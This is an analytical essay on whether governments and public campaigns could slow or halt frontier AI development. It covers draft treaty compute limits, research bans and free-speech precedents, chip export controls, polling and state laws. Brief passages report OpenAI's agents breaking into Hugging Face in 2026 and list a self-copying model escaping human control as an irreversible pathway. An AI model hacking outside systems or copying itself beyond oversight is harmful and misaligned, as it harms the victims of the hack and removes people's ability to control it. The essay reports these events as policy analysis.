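Governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the limit would have to drop to a single chip after about two and a half years, or after about 14 months if it fell tenfold a year. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored data centres, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work, but could encourage research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

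Officials would have to decide which research belongs in which category, even though many methods are useful for both. They could enforce a ban most easily against companies, universities and journals, because these depend on public money and legal approval. They could hardly stop someone from working out an idea at home. *Why a research ban?* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, accepts this and says some people might form underground networks. It argues that research would still slow greatly without corporate funding and open publication.

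American law makes a ban on publication especially difficult, because the First Amendment protects speech and courts are very reluctant to let the government block it in advance. The main exception concerns nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

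The US government tested its power to block publication in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly forbidding it would only restrict the magazine's rights. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. The case showed that a court might stop publication when the danger seems great enough, but no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

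A dispute over encryption is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned computer code. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting it online counted as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no guarantee of a prompt review in court. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

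Scher and colleagues cite the encryption rules as a precedent for restricting AI research, but the judges who considered those rules in Bernstein's case mostly ruled against the government. A law against publishing AI algorithms would face the same First Amendment objection, even if the government had signed a treaty requiring it. Congress would have a better chance in court with a law that defined the forbidden information narrowly and guaranteed quick review by a judge. A law limiting training runs would have a better chance still, since operating a data centre is conduct rather than speech. Model weights are somewhere between speech and conduct. The 1999 panel protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, but people don't read model weights to learn their author's ideas.

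### The researchers themselves

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that frontier development depends on a few hundred people. Governments could keep track of a group that small. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, check where they now worked, and place auditors in former AI companies. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In the 1990s the United States and other countries funded a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, to reduce their incentive to sell their skills.

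Many more people could learn to do the work. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people, but offers no evidence for the figure. Even if it were right, 70 of the conference attendees would be undeterred, about a third of the 199 people credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper. They would have to work without the money and chips that DeepSeek had, unless a government outside the agreement took them in. Tracking people will also become less useful as AI agents do more of the research.

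### Inspections and punishment

The draft lets any member request an inspection of a suspicious site. The country where the site is located would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the ruling council would have to agree to each inspection, and the council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

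Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own spies and satellites. They also hope that people working on secret projects would report them, and the draft requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Whistleblowers might well be the best source on a project too small to see from space, though the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist defected.

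A country caught violating the agreement would first face sanctions. If those failed, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Such threats are much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI chips. Their compliance would depend mainly on each believing that a halt was in its own interest.

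### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, later examined what could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to. He described 15 pathways in four groups and rated how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Untracked chips spread; chip production spreads | Owners defeat the monitoring |
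| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute | Distributed training improves; research restrictions fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; one that can operate and copy itself without people gets loose | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society depends on AI and supports it; world politics changes | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations |

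All five pathways he considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. If a company trained a dangerous model and then agreed to delete it, other countries could not confirm that every copy was gone, because training a model involves saving many copies across many chips. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so governments would have to monitor far more places to control its use than to control its training.

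The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he helped write the treaty, so they are not independent support for it. Some of the losses are only partial. Researchers cannot unlearn an algorithm that makes training ten times cheaper, but a later restriction could still delay the next one. The political entries are the least certain, because governments can change course quickly after an election or a disaster.

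Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more dangerous successor. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development. If a system like that qualifies, developers have already taken one of the steps he considers almost impossible to reverse. The draft treaty, by contrast, lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable of advancing AI research much. A similar agreement today would probably have to require monitoring of how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

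### Jumps, surveillance and cheating

Critics of a pause worry that progress would jump when it ended. Suppose governments froze the size of training runs for two years while the supply of chips grew fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year. Developers could then use 25 times as much compute, nine times as efficiently, raising effective compute 225-fold almost overnight. This exaggerates the likely jump, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research and allowing the council to limit chip production, which would reduce the jump further. But each measure would make the pause more expensive and harder to agree on.

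A gradual limit would avoid much of the jump. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm can find out by scaling up, which it cannot undo, or by waiting, which delays any benefits. It may know more than the regulator, and it has more to gain or less to lose than society. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by setting a ceiling on scale for each period and adjusting it as evidence arrives. In the model, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This is a good argument for slowing a technology instead of banning it, but it assumes that the regulator can enforce the ceiling on a single firm, and it does not cover a competitor in another country.

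Another objection is that enforcement would require too much surveillance. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It adds that a ban need not be invasive while AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, but would become much more invasive if people could develop advanced AI on laptops. This is a reasonable defence of inspecting large data centres, but it is less convincing about research, because far more people study machine learning than ever designed nuclear weapons, and the draft would restrict what they can teach and publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could help authoritarian governments, but think a company or state in sole control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

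A halt could also reward countries that cheat, because a secret project would gain more from the same progress if everyone else had stopped. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, which supports limits on AI, describes how any proposal for caution brings warnings that China, or the United States, will rush ahead. Advocates reply that nobody wins by building a machine that nobody can control, but this would deter only governments that believe it. A government that expects to control superintelligence would see the halt as a prisoner's dilemma and try to break it, so the agreement would need inspections good enough to catch cheating.

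### The record of chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is the most extensive use of chips to limit another country's AI development, but it is meant to preserve an American lead, not to slow American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Nvidia's second-best chip, the H200, was still the best China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to develop their own chips, and that China was probably many years behind.

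Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented in other countries could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Smuggling is harder to measure. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, and the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

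Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), the executive used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department had ignored such smuggling. If so, chips got past the controls partly because officials chose not to enforce them, and the smuggling is weak evidence about whether enforcement is possible.

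A rule the department issued on 16 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their top speed, that many chips would take about two months to train a model with as much compute as R1, but more than 40 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. The rule could therefore stop Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier run, but still let them train smaller models.

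The same rule formally repealed President Biden's broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters and data centres will now have to investigate who owns their customers. Officials will decide on licences for the rented computing case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many they grant.

Export controls have reduced China's access to chips, but its companies have stayed within months of the frontier on most tests. This is weak evidence that governments could halt AI research and better evidence that they can slow a competitor. Enforcement is also much harder when buyers, middlemen and a friendly government all want to evade the controls. A worldwide agreement would have China's cooperation, but it would have to restrain American companies too.

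### Other rules and the talks with China

The European Union can regulate the models themselves. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and must then assess and reduce serious risks from it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test these models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Act does not prohibit training above the threshold, and a company could keep a model out of Europe and still use it elsewhere to build the next one.

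The US government has avoided binding limits on American AI developers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Auditors might make companies more careful, but the accord gives no official the power to stop a training run.

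The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The new Congress meets in January 2027 and could hold hearings or attach conditions to spending. But President Trump can veto a law that slows AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The election alone therefore makes a binding American limit on AI only slightly more likely before he leaves office.

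*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new official dialogue on AI between the United States and China would meet by November. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that a person should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither account mentions limits on training or a way to check compliance. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

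### What is possible and what is likely

The American government already has the technical means to do most of what a slowdown would require. The leading American developers do most of their computing in buildings too large to hide, and the government could order them to report large training runs or limit the size of those runs. It already asks data centres on other continents who their customers are. It is much less certain that governments could enforce a lasting worldwide halt, because they do not yet have reliable ways to find small clusters, monitor chips remotely or confirm that people have stopped a line of research.

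Even the easier measures lack political support. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose starting with exchanges of information and building up to the full agreement. Barnett recommends cheap preparations that would not slow anyone now, such as making chips that report their location and having American and Chinese officials tell each other where their largest data centres are. The United States has its own reasons to want location-reporting chips, since they would make smuggling harder. China may refuse to help track chips as long as the information is used mainly to keep them out of China.

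## What public campaigns about AI risk have changed

Governments have the means to slow AI research, but few want to. Campaigners hope to change that by telling the public, researchers and officials how dangerous the technology could become. People who call the research unstoppable expect these campaigns to fail, because warnings don't reduce the profits or military advantages AI offers. Since 2023 campaigners have gathered tens of thousands of signatures, published a widely discussed book and demonstrated outside AI companies' offices. The results provide some evidence about who is right.

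### From a warning to a change in research

To succeed, a public campaign must get people to hear the warning, believe it, and care about it more than most of their other concerns. Enough of them must then press officials or companies to act, and that action must change the research.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose 80% of voters hear a warning, half of those believe it, 5% of the believers rank it among their main concerns, and 10% of those write to their representative. Only 0.2% of voters would then write. In an electorate of 170 million, that is 340,000 people, or about 780 for each member of the US House of Representatives. A member would notice 780 letters but would probably not fear losing an election over them.

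In this invented example, half of those who hear the warning already believe it, so persuading every doubter would only double the number of letters. Persuading every believer to treat it as a main concern would multiply the number by twenty. Polls suggest that real campaigns are in a similar position, since many people say they fear advanced AI but few rank it above their other concerns. There is no good evidence that a campaign has yet changed the pace of research.

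Campaigners can also bypass the public. Scientists can persuade a minister directly, and a small organisation can help a legislator write a bill. Several of the campaigns' clearest results came this way.

### Three open letters

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

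Nobody released a clearly better model than GPT-4 during those six months, but companies kept developing new models throughout, so the lack of a release does not show that the letter worked. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk, while The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that it had no effect on the industry's pace. Both could be right, but ChatGPT had already made AI a subject of worldwide discussion, and the institute has a reason to claim credit.

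The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a much shorter statement in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could sign without changing their plans because the statement called for no specific action.

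The May 2023 statement made it easier for officials to discuss extinction without seeming eccentric. Five months later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm from advanced AI but did not limit anyone's research. Both the statement and GPT-4 may have contributed to the declaration.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 700 people had signed it at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted over 50,000. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Prince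 Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

The 2025 statement set no end date for the prohibition, so it could last for decades. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, nevertheless said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures first (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent systems and pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. No country has adopted such a prohibition.

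Other campaigners have recruited organisations rather than celebrities. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unions and churches can ask their members to vote or write letters year after year, so their support may be more useful than a celebrity's signature.

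### The book and the protesters

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international halt to AI research as well as large training runs. The book's website argues that a ban on research would work better if people widely understood the danger. On this view, persuasion makes enforcement easier even when it doesn't produce a law by itself.

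The best measurement of how persuasive the book is comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. Before and after the talk, 89 of the roughly 180 attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity. They chose from ranges such as 40–60%, and the average estimate, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

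| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers changed their minds most, but they made up less than a fifth of the sample. Most of the audience already knew the arguments, and half the respondents had put the risk at around 50% or more before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

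Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and asked their questions immediately after the talk, when some people may have wanted to agree with the speaker. Soares was also studying his own effect on an audience. The results are reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of people who are new to the subject, but they don't show whether the change lasts or leads anyone to act.

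Protest groups have tried to pressure AI companies directly. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started his own outside Google DeepMind in London. Newspapers covered the strikes, but neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). Reichstadter and his co-founder had met in PauseAI, a larger group that does not allow civil disobedience, before they turned to more confrontational methods.

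The demonstrations are still small. More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The protesters demanded a pause in the development of advanced AI, but no company agreed to one.

### Many supporters, few single-issue voters

In polls, most Americans say they want restraint. In September 2025, 80% told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). In a Future of Life Institute poll that autumn, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" doesn't follow from his institute's poll, which found that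 5% supported unregulated development. The other 95% may include people who were unsure or who wanted ordinary regulation.

By September 2026, 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

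Support for a pause depends on how pollsters describe the alternative. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* puts support at 68% and opposition at 25%, with a majority in favour even among Republicans. A poll for Politico the same month asked people in the United States and five other countries to choose between pausing and continuing for the sake of large benefits. In each country, 45–51% chose a pause and 31–40% chose to continue. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44% chose a pause and 40% chose to continue.

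These questions measure which side people take, but not salience, which is how much weight they give an issue relative to others. Polls give very different results for salience depending on whether the pollster mentions AI first.

| Question | Pollster and date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI very important to your vote? | Pew, autumn 2026 | 44% (84% for the economy) |
| How much did AI and data centres affect your vote? | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
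| What matters most in your vote for Congress? | *New York Times* and Siena, October 2026 | AI and data centres: under 1% |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, July 2026 | Advances in computers and technology: under 0.5% |

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI came eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind abortion and gun policy. When Gallup (2026) let people name any problem, no more than 1% mentioned technology in any month from January to July. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, cites the *New York Times* poll in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* as a sign that AI did not decide many votes. That seems right, although a voter can care a great deal about AI without putting it first.

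A politician can sensibly ignore a majority if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 68% of voters favour a pause and 25% oppose it, but only 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it. A politician who backs the pause gains about 0.7% of voters and loses 2.5%. The opponents might include investors and employees of AI companies, who have more at stake than most supporters.

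Congressional staff seem to have judged the public's priorities accurately. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, a survey published in spring 2026, only 6% of senior staffers put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Even some disagreement with the campaigners is about priorities. In 2023, 26% of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36% of those who disagreed thought other problems were more important, which was the most common reason given.

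### Messages that lead people to act

Campaigners can try to make AI risk more prominent in people's minds by talking about more familiar harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper recommends building political demand around everyday worries, in the hope that this will also lead to measures against larger risks.

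Messages about catastrophe can still change what people say they think. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a small pilot experiment, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. This is weak evidence, because people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. The result is also compatible with the larger test, since people can become more concerned about extinction without acting on that concern.

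A campaign about AI's risks to children may produce rules that address only those risks. Cato expects the new Congress to find common ground on chatbots and young people's safety online. Such rules would shape AI products but could leave model training unaffected, so someone who wants to slow AI research would have gained little except experience and allies.

Opposition to data centres comes much closer to restraining capability research, although most opponents have reasons other than AI risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

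More than 500 local governments had approved bans or moratoriums on data centres before November, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*. Voters then passed 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including outright bans in 11 Ohio municipalities. If such measures delayed every new data centre by six months, and training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the largest training runs would be about 45% as large as they would have been without the delay.

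The real effect is probably much smaller, because companies can build elsewhere. Cato points out that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. But moving takes time, and Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. Objections to data centres over local water supplies may therefore slow AI research more than warnings about extinction do.

### The November elections

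Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Its backers include Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules, spent at least $54 million, with money from the investor Marc Andreessen and others.

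| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. His defeat angered many OpenAI employees. After they objected, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

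Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Many had campaigned against data centres or large technology companies. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Casar promised to make protection from "AI billionaires" a priority and that Senator Ed Markey promised subpoenas. However, the economy, the state of democracy and Trump's unpopularity could explain much of the result.

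Supporters of AI regulation need Trump's signature and 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so opponents have more than one chance to stop a bill. But the election may make politicians more afraid of seeming too friendly to AI companies.

### What the state laws require

Campaigners have had more success in state legislatures. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 with help from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Hinton and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

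Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, which relied more on disclosure, and Newsom signed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a narrower version than the legislature had passed.

| Bill | Result | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, and no release if a model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm |
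| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois followed with a frontier AI safety law, SB 315. None of these laws halts capability research or caps the size of a training run. SB 1047 would have gone furthest, since it could have kept a finished model off the market, but the developer could still have trained the next one.

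The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company may still comply to protect its reputation, and a report of a serious incident could give legislators a reason to pass a stronger law.

These laws are the best evidence that campaigners can change policy. A handful of organisations worked with a few legislators for several years, which is closer to what Yudkowsky called a local strategy than to a mass movement. The same method may not be able to produce a halt, because companies fought SB 1047 hard, were more willing to accept disclosure, and would presumably fight a limit on training much harder.

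### Warnings and incidents in 2026

California and New York had passed their laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the hack can't have caused them. Majorities of Americans also already supported restraint in 2025. In the summer of 2026, company leaders, politicians and volunteers began to treat the subject more urgently.

Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the hack. In the week of September when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", 681 people signed up. The rise after his warning was much larger than the rise after the hack, but Coxon was an insider speaking two months after a real attack, and the same words might have attracted far less attention a year earlier. One new protester told the reporter that both events had alarmed her.

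Incidents seem to explain more of what the companies did than public campaigns do. OpenAI cited the hack when it paused training in August, and Amodei cited it in his essay. Employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier" a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the hack. The hunger strikers of 2025 gave the companies hardly any legal or commercial reason to respond, and the companies did not answer them.

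Still, people cannot tell from an incident alone what to do about it. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy changes when a recognised problem, a prepared solution and a favourable political moment come together. Campaigners had spent years describing how AI agents might escape control, and they had bills and draft agreements ready when the Hugging Face attack happened. Without their warnings, people might plausibly have treated the attack as an ordinary computer security failure, but nobody can test this.

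The incidents and warnings did not make AI a leading concern for most voters. Gallup's July interviews ended the day before OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the attack, so they could not show its effect. But an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, taken after the attack, Coxon's resignation and several pauses in training, still found hardly anyone who voted mainly on AI.

### The nuclear freeze

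The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s drew far more demonstrators than campaigns about AI risk have. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. Most of the states that held referendums on a freeze that year approved it, and national polls often found support above 70%.

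The US House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze. The United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe that November. A year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. Many people agreed with the campaign but voted on other issues, as they do now with AI.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, arguing that public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiations. Other historians emphasise Gorbachev's arrival in 1985, Soviet economic trouble, Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, or the American military build-up. The treaty came more than five years after the New York demonstration,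 so other causes had plenty of time to contribute.

Some historians also think Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield in 1983 partly in response to the freeze movement, which campaigned to stop the nuclear arms race. If so, the movement helped start an expensive new weapons programme.

The freeze campaign is a discouraging precedent for halting AI research, but a better one for steering it. Campaigners did not get the freeze they asked for, but they may have helped make a narrower agreement possible. They also had time to wait for it. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase more than 3,000-fold in five years, so an AI campaign that took as long to have an effect as the freeze campaign may have would come too late to prevent much of what it opposed.

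### Whether the warnings sped AI up

Some critics think campaigners have made matters worse by drawing ambitious people into AI. Their first example is DeepMind. In 2010 two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. There they met Peter Thiel, an investor who also funded the institute. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers, and Google bought the company in 2014.

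OpenAI's origins are even more closely tied to fear of AI. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether people could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December.

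In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew first-hand why he had founded OpenAI, but he had a reason to tease a prominent critic, and he could not know what DeepMind would have done without the conference.

DeepMind might well have found another investor. Much of the progress that made modern AI possible also came from people who were not responding to warnings. In 2012, Hinton and two students showed that neural networks could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier methods. Google hired them the following year, and its researchers published the transformer in 2017. Even without OpenAI, Google would have had the chips, the researchers and a commercial reason to build larger models, though perhaps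 not as soon.

Altman's email supports the narrower criticism that fear of AI can become a reason to build it when people also believe nobody can stop it. Those who warn about how powerful AI will be can reduce this danger by also explaining how governments could restrain it.

A related accusation is that efforts to make AI safer encourage companies to build more powerful systems in the belief that somebody will find a solution in time. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues this in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, and wants a pause instead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, told him that such efforts might still raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Hunt's argument gives campaigners a reason to be careful about reassuring people, but it doesn't show that warning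 them was a mistake.

The warnings may have brought DeepMind and OpenAI into existence sooner, but they also brought people into safety research and produced the state laws. Estimating their net effect would require knowing how much later the same models would have appeared without them. Letters and emails from the time are the best evidence for particular decisions. For example, a record of other investors' offers to DeepMind would show whether Thiel's money was essential, and planning documents from Google could show how large a language model it intended to build before OpenAI published GPT-3.

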